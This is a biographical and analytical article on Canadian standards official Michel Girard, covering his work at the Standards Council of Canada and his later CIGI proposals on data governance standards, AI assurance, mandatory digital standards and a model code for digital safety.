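# Michel Girard: career and work on standards for data and artificial intelligence

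## Who is Michel Girard, and what did he do at the Standards Council of Canada?

Michel Girard is a Canadian specialist in technical standards. From 2009 to 2018 he worked at the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the federal Crown corporation that oversees standard-setting in the country, and became its vice-president, strategy. He then became a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, where he writes about standards for data and artificial intelligence.

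Standards officials came to matter in AI policy because governments already rely on standards to regulate products. Legislators require a medical device or a gas furnace to be safe, and regulators usually take the technical detail from a standard, a document in which a committee of interested parties sets requirements for a product, service or system. Similarly, Parliament can require an automated decision system to be fair, but somebody has to write down what its operator must do and how an auditor would check. According to its *Annual Report 2018-2019* (2019), the Standards Council of Canada accredited the CIO Strategy Council, a membership body since renamed the Digital Governance Council, in 2018–19 to write national standards on the ethical use of data and AI.

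### From draft to legal obligation

Canada's procedure for developing standards is slow and rule-bound, and Girard assumes it in most of his later proposals. Girard (2023) describes it in detail in *Enhancing Compliance with Privacy Legislation through Standardization*. An accredited standards development organization, such as the Canadian Standards Association (CSA), first posts a notice of intent on SCC's Central Notification System. It has to show that no international standard covers the subject, that a new one would bring a net benefit and that at least one group of stakeholders wants it. Interested parties then have 15 days to object, for instance because they would prefer that a different organization do the work. SCC does not permit duplicate national standards, or a domestic standard where an international one would serve. In the second case, an accredited organization can adopt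 the international text, generally without changes.

If the notice stands, the organization recruits a technical committee, usually of 16 to 32 people, with a balance of industry, regulators, academic or technical experts, and consumers. A volunteer chairs the committee, and a secretary from the organization manages the procedure and the drafts. A stakeholder often supplies a "seed document" as a starting point. The committee works through the text section by section, puts the draft out for public review, and must accept or reject every comment and record each decision. Members vote on the final version. Approval takes "much more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity", and at least one member from each stakeholder group must vote in favour. After translation, the organization sends the text to SCC for approval as a National Standard of Canada. The committee reconvenes within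 five years to reaffirm, revise or withdraw the standard. SCC has loosened the approval step somewhat by allowing qualifying organizations, from April 2017, to declare that their own standards met the national requirements, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *2017–2018 Annual Report* (2018).

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets a standard. A manufacturer of consumer goods contracts with a certification body that SCC has accredited. The body tests prototypes and production samples, and compliant products carry its mark. Government inspectors visit shops and take unmarked goods off the shelves, but regulators do not retest certified products unless consumers report systematic defects. When a standard covers how an organization is run, as the ISO 9000 series on quality management does, auditors examine the organization instead.

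Standards are voluntary until a contract or regulation requires them. Regulators usually do this through incorporation by reference, which means naming the standard in a regulation, and Girard distinguished several forms of it. A regulator can name one dated edition, which gives legal certainty but keeps the rule from changing when the standard is updated. It can instead name the standard "as amended from time to time", so that each new edition takes effect automatically and the committee that writes the standard can in practice change the rule. A regulator can also add stricter requirements of its own, or keep a list of recognized standards outside the regulation, as Health Canada does with more than 200 standards for medical devices. Very occasionally, legislators copy the text of a standard into law, as Parliament did when it put the CSA's privacy code into a schedule of the federal private-sector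 privacy act of 2000. For AI, Girard drafted a one-line clause that would require a system to conform to a named national standard on automated decisions.

Regulators therefore make two decisions about a standard. They vote on it in committee, and each later decides whether to adopt it in its own jurisdiction, with or without changes. The committee vote does not bind the later decision.

### A historian in the public service

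Most of what is known about Girard's earlier career comes from author notes that he or his institutions supplied. *Michel Girard*, a biographical page from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, lists a master's degree and a doctorate in history from the University of Ottawa and 22 years as an executive in the public and not-for-profit sectors. He was acting director of education and compliance at the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency, corporate secretary at Agriculture Canada, director of international affairs at Environment Canada, and director of the CSA's Ottawa office. The page gives no dates for these posts, so the order here assumes that it lists them from latest to earliest, as such notes generally do. That would make the CSA job his last before SCC.

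He is probably also the Michel F. Girard of the university's history department who wrote about the Commission of Conservation, a federal advisory body abolished in 1921. Girard (1991), in *The Commission of Conservation as a Forerunner to the National Research Council*, argued that the government abolished it because it kept advocating conservation after the country had lost interest. Saint-Pierre (1995), in *GIRARD, Michel F., L'écologisme retrouvé*, reviewed the book based on Girard's doctoral thesis on the same commission. The name, university and discipline match, but there is no thesis listed in the author notes, so the match is not certain.

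Girard's title at SCC was Vice-President, Strategy. He used it in 2014, and again in 2016 before a parliamentary committee. An April 2018 presentation gives the same title on its first slide, but "Vice-President, Strategy and Stakeholder Engagement" on the contact slide at the end. His successors also had the longer title. Richard Tremblay was appointed on 4 February 2019, according to the Canadian Electrical Wholesaler's *SCC Appoints Richard Tremblay Vice-President, Strategy and Stakeholder Engagement* (2019), and Pierre Bilodeau joined SCC in 2021.

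SCC had created a policy branch, the forerunner of the strategy branch, in 2010. According to Girard, its jobs were to prepare Canadian positions for the standards chapters of trade agreements, to align the standards that different Canadian governments cite in their regulations, and to help innovative companies shape international standards. His author notes credit him with leading programmes that mostly fall into these areas.

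### Old references, thawing ground and trade

A reference to a specific edition of a standard goes out of date when a committee publishes a new edition and nobody amends the regulation. The Monitoring Standards in Regulations project addressed this problem. In *Incorporation by Reference of Standards in Regulations*, Girard (2014) explained to a legal conference how the project's database worked. The legal software firm Lexum had built a tool that searched the text of Canadian regulations for the acronyms of standards bodies and displayed the matches. SCC could then tell a department which of its references were out of date, and provinces could compare their requirements. In May 2014 SCC was tracking more than 1,000 references in 102 federal regulations, and Girard told the conference that a high proportion of federal and provincial references were out of date.

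He connected this to a shortage of people. The stock of Canadian standards had fallen from 3,780 in 2010 to 2,901 in 2014, while that of the three main international bodies had grown from 26,943 to 30,334. He spoke of a "hollowing out" of the expertise needed to keep Canadian documents current. However, most of the fall came before 2013, and he later gave a figure of 2,978 for 2016, so the decline had more or less stopped.

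The Northern Infrastructure Standards Initiative addressed standards that were becoming outdated as the climate changed. Permafrost is melting and snow loads are changing, so a building can meet the standard and still fail. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) reported that new standards were under way in 2017–18 for wastewater treatment, fire-resilient building design and erosion protection in northern communities, along with an updated guideline on building in permafrost. The climate-ready infrastructure programme extended this approach to the whole country, with work on extreme precipitation and weather monitoring stations and an inventory of existing infrastructure standards. SCC rated most of these targets as exceeded, but they were mostly targets for starting documents, which would not yet have changed how anyone builds.

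According to his author notes, Girard also managed the negotiation of standardization clauses in the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with the European Union and in the Canadian Free Trade Agreement, which covers trade between provinces and territories. Under CETA, each side can keep its own standards, but once the agreement's conformity assessment protocol is fully in force, a laboratory in Canada can test a product against European requirements before the manufacturer ships it, and European laboratories can do the same for Canada. SCC and its European counterpart began with equipment for potentially explosive atmospheres. Within Canada, SCC was trying to cut the number of separate processes for issuing one registration number from 13 to two, but it rated its wider effort to align standards under the domestic agreement only "partially achieved" because negotiators had not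 settled which sectors to include.

### Makers and takers

On 25 February 2016 Girard and Stephen Head, SCC's manager of strategy, appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology, at its fourth meeting of the 42nd Parliament. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2016), Girard told members that SCC had 93 staff and a budget of about $21 million. A search had found more than 5,000 references to standards in federal, provincial and territorial regulations. Only 39% of the standards that federal regulators had incorporated came from Canada. Girard's budget figure is close to the $20.6 million that the Office of the Auditor General of Canada gives for SCC's expenses in 2015–16. He put the federal share of revenue at a little under half, but it was about 52% by the Auditor General's figures.

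His main point was that Canadian innovators should become standards "makers" internationally as opposed to standards "takers", if the country wanted them to export. He did not mean this for every field. The SCC witnesses told the committee that a search had found some 335,000 technical standards available online, far too many for Canada to match, and that the country should often just use what others had written. Where Canadian technology led, it had to "go international and participate and win". (They also said that the major organizations publish more than 35,000 new standards a year. That is hard to square with Girard's 2014 count, in which the three main international bodies maintained about 30,000 between them in total.)

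A country may want to be a standards maker because being a taker can bring delays and extra costs. Canada and the United States each revise their electrical codes every three years, and Canadian regulators may accept a change one cycle late, which delays new products. SCC and an industry association had also studied water heaters and found that a manufacturer had to certify one more than once, sometimes three or four times, to sell it across Canada. This added as much as 2% to 4% to the price.

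Lloyd Longfield, a Liberal member who had run manufacturing plants, asked about small firms. Girard conceded that they often struggle to take part because they lack time and money, and said that SCC set aside $1 million a year to help fund Canadian participation in international committees. SCC managed about 450 "mirror committees", the Canadian groups that follow international ones, so an even split would have given each only a little over $2,000. The witnesses put the cost of developing a single new standard at $200,000 to $300,000.

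Another Liberal member, Chandra Arya, passed on a complaint from the technology sector that SCC and its accredited organizations were not proactive, and gave cloud computing as his example. The SCC side replied that industry should decide when to participate and with what resources. That reply fits poorly with Girard's 2014 talk, in which he wanted to move away from an "ad-hoc, bottom up approach" and set strategic priorities as well. He had also just told Longfield that utilities had installed smart meters before any programme existed to certify their safety, and that industry and regulators sometimes think about the ramifications only after installation. If so, waiting for industry to ask can mean that products are in use before there is a way to certify their safety.

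The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) took a more active approach with its Standards and Innovation programme. The programme grew out of three pilot projects, on control-screen graphics for power plants, the measurement of nanoscale objects and marine sensors, and became a five-year plan to support 63 proposals. One case SCC described was CarbonCure, a Nova Scotia company that injects carbon dioxide into concrete as it is mixed. To expand, the company needed the concrete standard to list its process as an acceptable method. SCC was helping it to get a new annex into the standard, and then to get the references to that standard updated in the national construction codes, which provinces adopt as law. In 2017–18 SCC assessed and engaged 83 companies and advanced six new proposals, but these figures don't measure how much the companies sold as a result.

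In April 2018, Girard argued in *Helping Canadian Companies Scale-Up Through Standards Setting* (Girard, 2018) that standards are not neutral, because they reflect the views of whoever invests time and expertise in writing them. Other countries had understood this. China managed 72 technical committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), several of them on subjects of direct interest to Canada, such as aluminum ores and pipelines. Japan had proposed an ISO committee on fine bubble technology in 2013, lobbied other members for it and won the secretariat. In his view, Canada had protected its established resource and manufacturing industries well enough but was missing its chances in new sectors. The potential gain was large because Canada's exports are so concentrated. In 2014, 836 firms that sold to 20 or more countries accounted for $151 billion of the country's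 $469 billion in exports. These firms are the most likely to meet conflicting requirements abroad.

SCC planned for its staff to pick promising innovations, argue abroad that Canada should lead the relevant standard, find allies, and help Canadians win election as committee chairs and secretaries. They would then try to embed Canadian intellectual property in the standard where appropriate, design certification programmes around it, and persuade Canadian regulators to cite it.

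This is coherent as industrial policy, but it is in tension with the other reason for having standards, which is that regulators trust a standard because a balanced committee wrote it. A public body was coaching one company to lead the committee and then recommending the product to regulators. The voting rules and the regulator's separate decision are real protections, but they work less well if the people who would object cannot afford to attend, and Girard had told Parliament two years earlier that small firms often could not. Data governance and AI do not appear in the 2018 slides. They became his subject at CIGI.

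## How did he come to work on data and AI standards?

Girard moved from SCC to CIGI between April 2018, when he was still giving presentations as vice-president, and December 2018, when CIGI published his first policy brief. His author notes do not explain the move, and no other account of it is known.

His SCC work shows little sign of his later focus on data and AI standards. At the 2016 committee hearing, after a question about cloud computing, Chandra Arya asked who set standards for encryption and security. Girard replied that he didn't know and would have to check, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #4 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He had just explained that the federal industry department, not SCC, coordinated Canada's part in international telecommunications standards, so some of the digital field was outside SCC's remit. In his April 2018 slides, Girard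 listed a lack of "foundational definitions, regulations and standards in emerging areas" among the obstacles to innovation. The slides do not apply this complaint to data, as he did eight months later.

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) was taking more interest in data by then. Besides accrediting the CIO Strategy Council, it set up an advisory committee in 2018–19 to help Canadian organizations deal with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Girard may have been involved in either decision, but neither appears among the programmes credited to him in his author notes.

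### The case for a roadmap

Companies and public bodies hold data that others could usefully analyse. In his December 2018 brief, *Canada Needs Standards to Support Big Data Analytics*, Girard argued that most of them would not share it until there were clear rules on ownership, consent, aggregation, storage and disposal. The large technology companies don't have this problem, because they collect data from the users of their own platforms. The lack of rules therefore holds back Canadian firms while the large companies pull ahead.

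He wanted standards to settle definitions and measurements first, then set rules for grading and pooling data and minimum requirements for privacy. Grading matters because a buyer can't easily judge a data set from outside. With an agreed grade, people could trade data somewhat as they trade wheat.

Girard judged that Canada had "virtually no institutional capacity" for standards in information and communications technology, apart from the standards consortium that the CIO Strategy Council had created that year. For decades Canadian firms had adapted to rules that the technology giants set through American-led consortia and open-source projects. He was applying his earlier argument about standards makers and takers to data. He proposed a "standards collaborative" to draw up a roadmap for the field.

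His judgement of Canada's capacity may be a little harsh, since people there were following international work on these subjects. By 2021 the country had a mirror committee on AI, but its chair was a standards officer at Microsoft Canada. Some of the expertise came from the large companies whose influence worried him.

A month later, in *Big data analytics need standards to thrive* (2019), Girard warned that if industry and governments waited, people would be harmed first and a patchwork of regulations and permits would follow, as had happened with earlier disruptive technologies. He also wanted the standards written on open platforms, so that many groups could take part and would be more willing to comply.

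### What the SCC collaborative did

In the summer of 2019, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) set up a body much like the one he had described, the Data Governance Standardization Collaborative. SCC's *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap* (2021) presents it as a response to the Digital Charter, ten principles that the federal government had published that May. The Collaborative used a method that the American National Standards Institute, SCC's counterpart in the United States, had developed over 15 years. The roadmap does not credit Girard with the idea, but its membership list shows that he was an academic member of the steering committee and co-chaired the working group on data collection, organization and grading with Eric Rancourt of Statistics Canada.

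More than 220 people took part, from governments, industry, universities, civil society, Indigenous organizations and standards bodies. They reduced hundreds of possible topics to 35 issues, looked for existing standards on each, and recommended how to fill the gaps. They also studied health data, digital identity in banking, and food supply chains. One example of a gap in standards came during the pandemic, when health regions had no common codes for protective equipment. As a result, Canada could deliver equipment to health workers but not specify exactly which type they needed.

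The collaborative had hoped to finish by the end of 2020, but the industry minister launched the roadmap on 28 June 2021. The 2021 federal budget gave SCC $8.4 million over five years and $2.3 million in ongoing funding to continue this work and carry out some of the recommendations, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne marks the launch of the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative* (2021). The roadmap is a plan for standards and sets no requirements. In it, SCC also conceded that the number of digital standards was adding to the confusion, which is a reason to coordinate them and perhaps also to write fewer.

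### The data value chain

The second main idea in Girard's early CIGI work is the data value chain, the sequence of collecting data, giving access to it and analysing it. In *Standards for the Digital Economy*, Girard (2019) traced the demand for data value chains to Canada's Economic Strategy Tables, six government panels that brought together more than 80 industry and thought leaders. The agri-food panel had complained that farm and food businesses collected plenty of data but stored it in different formats and on different platforms, so nobody could combine it.

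Girard illustrated the chain with food, from farm inputs to waste disposal. For a simpler example, suppose ten hospitals want to pool their records and train a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted.

The hospitals collect the data. In Girard's scheme, data engineers at each hospital would describe how the records were made, grade their quality, tag them so that others can trace who owns them, and obtain permission to release them. The engineers need standards for definitions, data set descriptions and quality grades. Without these, two hospitals could use the same term for different things. A similar problem arose during the pandemic, when different parts of Canada measured positive COVID-19 tests differently, according to the Standards Council of Canada.

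A separate organization grants access, and Girard expected new bodies, run mainly by "data controllers", to take on this role. In the hospital case, such a body would check who was asking for records, remove or aggregate personal details, decide where the records are kept and for how long, monitor their use and enforce limits on reuse. It could copy the records into one pool, or leave them where they are and issue credentials to approved users. Either way, it needs standards for privacy and retention, and above all for the application programming interface (API), through which one computer system requests data from another. The collaborative's health group suggested HL7 FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records that Britain and the United States already used.

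Data scientists and AI specialists then do the analysis, perhaps at a university, hospital or small company. The hospitals would tell them which problems are most urgent and test the model as it develops. Girard wanted standards at this stage to ensure that algorithms comply with regulations and that people can trust them. For the readmission model, that could mean checking whether it is equally accurate for different groups of patients and whether a doctor can see why it flagged someone. The partners must also agree on who owns the model, and Girard suggested pooling the intellectual property.

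His headings for these segments are almost identical to the names of three of the collaborative's four working groups. The brief came out in September 2019, shortly after SCC set up the collaborative, so it isn't clear who took the names from whom.

Girard wrote that value chains across organizations "currently do not exist" in Canada and blamed the risks and uncertainties of sharing. The collaborative's case studies support him only in part. Health data already moved between organizations, though with difficulty. A standard could help with some of the obstacles, such as the poor contracts that family doctors had negotiated with software vendors without expert advice. However, a standard makes sharing cheaper and safer without giving organizations a reason to share, and the food group found that many businesses saw no clear benefit in going digital at all. One participant suggested paying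 farmers per head of livestock to cover the cost of collecting and sharing data.

The brief partly meets this objection, since Girard expected organizations to put a price on their data. He also asked the government to consult the industry panels on whether his model was adequate, and suggested pilot projects. The model was therefore an untested proposal, and pilots would have been a good way to find out whether a lack of standards or of incentives was the larger problem.

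### A task force for like-minded countries

In 2020 Girard extended the argument across borders by proposing a Data Standards Task Force, first in a long CIGI paper, *Standards for digital cooperation*, and then in a shorter brief, *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation* (Girard, 2020). Its two mandates would be to enable interoperability standards, so that data collected on one platform could be used on another, and to develop data governance standards on matters such as ownership, privacy, security and the country in which data is stored. Regulators would use the governance standards to control the big American platforms, namely Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google.

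The aim was a "single data zone", in which trustworthy data would circulate freely among countries with similar values. For instance, if Canada and Japan both belonged, a Japanese laboratory could train its model on the ten hospitals' records under rules both countries had accepted.

Girard's model for the new body was the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols. He wanted the body to produce standards in much less than the usual two or three years, and to keep some of them "evergreen" by updating them continuously instead of every five years. It would also maintain a registry of existing standards and write new ones in a form computers can interpret.

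United Nations agencies often set international standards, including those for civil aviation, shipping and food safety. Governments created those agencies by treaty because regulators and industry wanted them. Girard saw no similar demand for a data agency. The UN had launched initiatives on digital governance since 2002, and in 2018 the secretary-general convened a panel led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. The panel agreed that global data standards were missing, but it did not recommend a new UN body to write them. Girard partly blamed the rivalry between the United States and China. American participation in digital standards bodies had declined while China's influence grew, and from May 2019 American export controls on the Chinese manufacturer Huawei restricted that participation further. He therefore expected little American support for a new UN agency.

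He suggested starting with a few countries, possibly under a trade agreement. The agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico and the trans-Pacific partnership already protect the flow of data across borders. Canada's agreement with the European Union, for which he had negotiated the standards clauses, at least provides for a dialogue on electronic commerce. His CIGI colleagues Patrick Leblond and Susan Ariel Aaronson had similarly proposed a data standards board for Canada, the European Union, the United States and Japan. Robert Fay, also at CIGI, had proposed a "Digital Stability Board" modelled on the body that coordinates financial regulation.

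The plan has problems. American disengagement would also weaken a small alliance, since the platforms it was meant to regulate are American. The UN panel had warned that competing standards would reduce trust and discourage cooperation, and a zone that left out China could produce such standards. Girard assumed that a global agreement was out of reach, so he was comparing the zone with having no common rules. That comparison is reasonable, but it makes the zone a second-best solution.

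Girard wanted the task force to involve more groups than traditional standards bodies do and to finish sooner. Canadian committees are slow partly because they must answer every public comment, and it is hard to see how a committee could hear from more people, on more contentious subjects, in less time. The brief also does not specify who would pay for the task force or what would happen to a country that ignored its standards.

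In 2020, during Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency, Girard submitted the plan to the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20 governments. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation* (2020), the version he prepared for the T20, adds an appeal for interested G20 countries to begin the process. Girard also resubmitted his value chain brief to the T20. No government appears to have taken up the proposed task force.

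### From data to algorithms

His other papers from this period address weak points in the data value chain. *Helping Organizations Master Data Governance* (Girard, 2020) examines how a single organization handles its data. AI had become cheap enough for most organizations to use, but he thought many data projects failed because staff were not equipped to label data, manage access rights or draw insights from AI. No standard existed for corporate policies on ethics, transparency and trust in data value chains, so he listed the issues such a standard should cover. In another brief, he proposed voluntary standards for data captured in public spaces.

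Connected devices, such as cameras and industrial sensors, supply much of the data at the start of the chain, and insecure devices can leak or corrupt it. In a July 2020 brief, *Standards for cybersecure IoT devices*, Girard called standards and certification "the last line of defence" against criminals and hostile states, because no broad regulation covered these devices.

He applied this to mobile networks in *Standards for a Secure 5G Infrastructure* (Girard, 2021), written for a workshop that the Wilson Center organized with CIGI and a Mexican university. Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung were the only companies outside China that supplied 5G equipment. Earlier networks kept their core functions separate from the equipment at the edge, but 5G blends the two, which gives attackers more ways in. Girard wanted Canada, the United States and Mexico to agree on common standards and write a "5G safety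 code", similar to the electrical and plumbing codes that Canadian regulators already cite.

A safety code would address some of his worries better than others. A laboratory can test whether a device encrypts its traffic. He also feared that a foreign manufacturer might cripple a network by deliberately delaying upgrades. Testing the equipment before installation would not reveal that intention, so governments would have to judge the supplier as well as the product.

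The link to AI is clearest in a later paper, CIGI's *A Canadian framework for data reuse*. Girard argued that Canada was making progress in protecting people against the misuse of data but had neglected its reuse, and that data scientists cannot train algorithms without large amounts of data. He called for data strategies for each sector, certified data professionals, common standards, a secure system for transmitting data, and experiments in different ways of sharing it. He made a similar case in a Globe and Mail article. According to a summary by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Op-ed: Common standards could help Canada's AI sector grow*, he wrote that Canadian AI start-ups were searching for data while large technology companies could use their resources to gather it.

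In these arguments, AI is mainly a user of data, and standards are a way to supply that data. Girard also increasingly saw AI itself as something that needed checking. He had called for trustworthy algorithms in a sentence or two of his value chain brief, and by August 2020 he was warning organizations that using AI would bring new problems of ethics and bias. After the data reuse paper he wrote *A two-track approach for trustworthy AI*, on how to certify and verify the AI in products and services.

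## How does he propose to make AI and other digital technologies comply with the law?

Between 2022 and 2024, Girard published four proposals for getting organizations to comply with rules on AI, privacy and other digital matters. All start from his view that Canada already does this well for physical products. In his September 2023 paper on privacy, he reported that federal, provincial and territorial regulations contained 6,073 references to standards and safety codes in 2020. Laboratories and certification bodies check millions of products a year, and he wrote that defects seldom cause injuries, although he gave no figures. Doing the same for software is harder, particularly when somebody first has to decide what counts as fair.

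### Products and services

In *A Two-Track Approach for Trustworthy AI* (2022), Girard proposed two ways to check AI systems. Existing certification bodies would check AI inside physical products against objective criteria. AI that interacts with people or helps deliver a service would go through a new track, with criteria that also include values and ethics. Professionals would examine these systems using assurance, a practice from accounting in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence and gives an opinion.

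For example, the product track could cover a table saw that uses a camera and a small neural network to stop the blade when a hand comes too close. A committee could require the blade to stop within a set number of milliseconds in each of 1,000 trials, with different hands, gloves and lighting. A laboratory would run the trials on a prototype, and a second competent laboratory should get the same result. The certification body would later test samples from the factory.

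For the service track, Girard listed five elements of an assurance engagement: three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence, and a conclusion. If a bank used AI to decide who gets a small loan, the parties would be the bank, an accountant who examines it, and the borrowers and regulators who rely on the accountant's opinion. The subject matter could be the past year's lending decisions, which the accountant would measure against the criteria. The accountant could gather evidence by rerunning a sample of applications, and would then draw a conclusion.

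Choosing the criteria is the hard part. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from each of two neighbourhoods, and 800 from the first and 600 from the second would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so it would make no errors but would approve 80% of applicants from the first neighbourhood and 60% from the second. The bank would pass a standard that requires equal error rates but fail one that requires equal approval rates. The accountant can measure both rates, but somebody else has to decide which the standard requires. In Girard's scheme, the committee that writes the standard would often make that choice.

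Girard thought that ISO/IEC 17029, an international accreditation standard published in 2019, had opened this work to accountants, engineers and other chartered professionals. The standard sets requirements for bodies that verify claims rather than test products. An industry association can also use it to run its own verification programme, with rules on competence, evidence and reporting.

He also suggested that a firm could ask an employee who belonged to a chartered profession to carry out the engagement and issue an opinion. This would be cheap, but the opinion would lose much of the independence that gives it value. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which also adapts ideas from accounting, proposes outside assurers to minimize conflicts of interest. These assurers examine both how developers built a system and its results, and can start during development.

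In *Toward a Model Code for Digital Safety*, Girard (2024) pointed out that testing prototypes and production samples does not work for generative AI, because it keeps changing, so organizations would also need ongoing monitoring to keep their validation. Few seem to want it so far. In *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, Pratt reported from a workshop that AI assurers do most of their work before deployment, and that clients request monitoring afterwards less than any other service. Change after testing is also a problem for the product track, since the saw's manufacturer could update its software after the sale.

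### A standard on request

Both tracks need standards to check against, but under the usual Canadian method nobody in government can commission a standard that will be binding. A committee writes a voluntary standard, and a regulator may later incorporate it by reference by drafting or amending a regulation. In CIGI's *Canada needs its "New Approach" to streamline digital rulemaking* (2023), Girard proposed amending the Statutory Instruments Act, the federal law on how regulations are made, so that mandatory standards, technical specifications and conformity assessment programmes would themselves be statutory instruments.

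Parliament would still pass a law setting out what organizations must do and the penalties if they don't. The minister would ask SCC for a standard on how to comply, possibly while the law was still in draft. An accredited organization would presumably take on the work and convene a committee that included regulators. The finished standard would have the force of law without a separate regulation naming it. As openparliament.ca records, Girard told a Commons committee in May 2024 that standards were "merely a footnote" in the current *Statutory Instruments Act* (1985), which mentions them only as documents that a regulation can incorporate. Parliament has not made the change. The act was last amended in 2015, according to Justice Canada's June 2026 consolidation.

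There is a good case for keeping technical detail out of regulations. TheFutureEconomy.ca's *How Standards will Modernize Canadian Regulatory Policy* gives the example of Canada's rules on secure electronic signatures, which were supposed to encourage the use of such signatures. The government wrote technical provisions into the regulation and did not amend it for a decade. The provisions are now outdated, expensive to implement and a barrier to adoption. The five-year review of standards is meant to prevent this.

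Girard's main argument was speed. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #124 for Government Operations and Estimates*, he said that Canada had no chance of regulating AI before 2028, but that mandatory requests could produce AI standards within a year. The second claim has some support, since the CIO Strategy Council's national standard on automated decision systems is dated 2019, only a year after the council's accreditation. However, that standard was voluntary, and people have more reason to fight over one that will bind them.

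He borrowed the name and the method from the European Union. Since 1985, EU legislators have set only essential requirements in many product laws, and the European Commission has asked standards bodies to supply the detail. A company that follows the resulting "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Girard overstated the force of these European standards when he told the committee that industry has to comply with them. A company can ignore a harmonised standard and demonstrate compliance with the law in some other way. His Canadian version would be stricter. If a European committee writes a poor standard, a company with a better method can still use that method, though with more paperwork, but a Canadian company might not have that option if the standard itself were law.

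### The European test

Girard gave the EU's AI Act as an example of this method. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for 10 standards to support the act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. The two bodies' joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the standards.

The work ran late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A month later, at a meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission was still pressing for the standards, which the European Trade Union Confederation called "long-overdue" in its account in CEN-CENELEC's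 *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

The first of them, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, and only the citation brings the presumption of conformity. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

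The first standard took about two years and seven months from December 2023, the date Girard gave for the Commission's request. It took at least three and a half years from the 2022 draft of the request, which his 2024 brief cites. The Commission had therefore prepared its request while the law was still in draft, as he recommends for Canada, but the standards were late.

EN 18286 was also probably one of the easier standards to agree on, because committees have decades of experience with quality management from the ISO 9000 series. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for a quality management system, covering governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. But a company can keep excellent records and still sell a biased hiring tool. Other standards in the set are to cover subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

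Ordinary regulation would not necessarily have been faster. A European committee has to reconcile many countries, and a Canadian one could start from the European text. But the delay does make compliance harder. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organizations that develop AI, called harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the act. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, which is hardest for small companies. Girard's one-year estimate looks plausible for a single, fairly narrow standard but too optimistic for everything a broad AI law would need.

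### Privacy regulators at the table

Girard's proposal on privacy would require no new legislation and draws on the history of the CSA's privacy code. In the 1990s, Ontario's privacy commissioner and two officials from the Ontario and federal commissioners' offices joined the committee that wrote the code. The association published it in March 1996, with 10 principles on how organizations should collect, use, disclose and protect personal information. One of the association's subsidiaries offered three levels of recognition: an organization could declare that it intended to apply the code, have someone verify that it had done so, or register.

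No other country had tried a voluntary privacy scheme of this kind. Pressure then grew to make the code mandatory. Parliament copied the code into the federal privacy act but left out the workbook, guidance and codes of practice that the association had written to help organizations apply it. Girard called the code a success story, but he also wrote that few privacy compliance programmes had succeeded in Canada in almost 30 years of privacy legislation. He thought this was because businesses won't put time into a standard that is meant to become mandatory unless they know from the start that regulators are taking part.

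He therefore proposed that the federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners form a Regulatory Authority Advisory Body. SCC already uses this name for groups of safety regulators, such as the chief inspectors responsible for boilers or electrical equipment, who have met in national bodies since the 1930s. The commissioners would agree on which standards they needed, ask standards organizations to develop any that were missing, help write them, and work with accountants and other professions on ways to check compliance. Each commissioner would then decide separately whether to adopt the result. They could meet on their own, or in a wider council with industry and consumers that set aside time for regulators to meet privately.

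This would help small companies decide which standards to follow. SCC's advisory committee on Europe's privacy law listed about 20 international standards that would help companies comply with it, and a small company can't easily tell which of these a Canadian regulator would accept. But the committee warned that following the standards would not be enough to comply with the law, so a commissioner's approval of a standard could reassure companies more than it should.

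Girard's answer to concerns about commissioners' independence is that a vote in committee binds nobody, which is true in law. But a commissioner may later investigate a company that fully followed a standard the commissioner's own staff helped write. Ruling against the company would be awkward, and the company would point out the staff's involvement. Electrical inspectors face some of the same pressure, but it is usually easier to establish whether an appliance caught fire than whether a company's use of data was reasonable.

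### A building code for digital services

Girard's 2024 brief bases its proposal on the model codes used in construction, such as the National Building Code. A model code has two parts. The main text sets out values and objectives, and the annexes list the standards that the code's governing body accepts as ways to meet them. Girard traced the building code's values to the unsafe and unsanitary housing of the early twentieth century. Those values include human dignity (drinking water, toilets and heating), safety in a fire and reasonable cost.

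In 2024 the Digital Governance Council began exploring whether a similar code could work for digital safety. Girard proposed a task force of civil society groups, professionals, interested organizations and government officials. Its working groups would write a module for each subject, review existing standards, and ask a standards organization to develop one where none existed. He expected the code to need hundreds of standards. The first modules would cover shared digital infrastructure in fields such as health and agriculture, and later ones could cover social media, digital platforms and generative AI.

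For example, the body of a module on generative AI might require that viewers be able to tell when a video is synthetic. The annex might then list a technical standard for embedding a label in the file and a test of whether the label survives cropping or compression. If a better labelling method were developed, the task force could update the annex without changing the objective.

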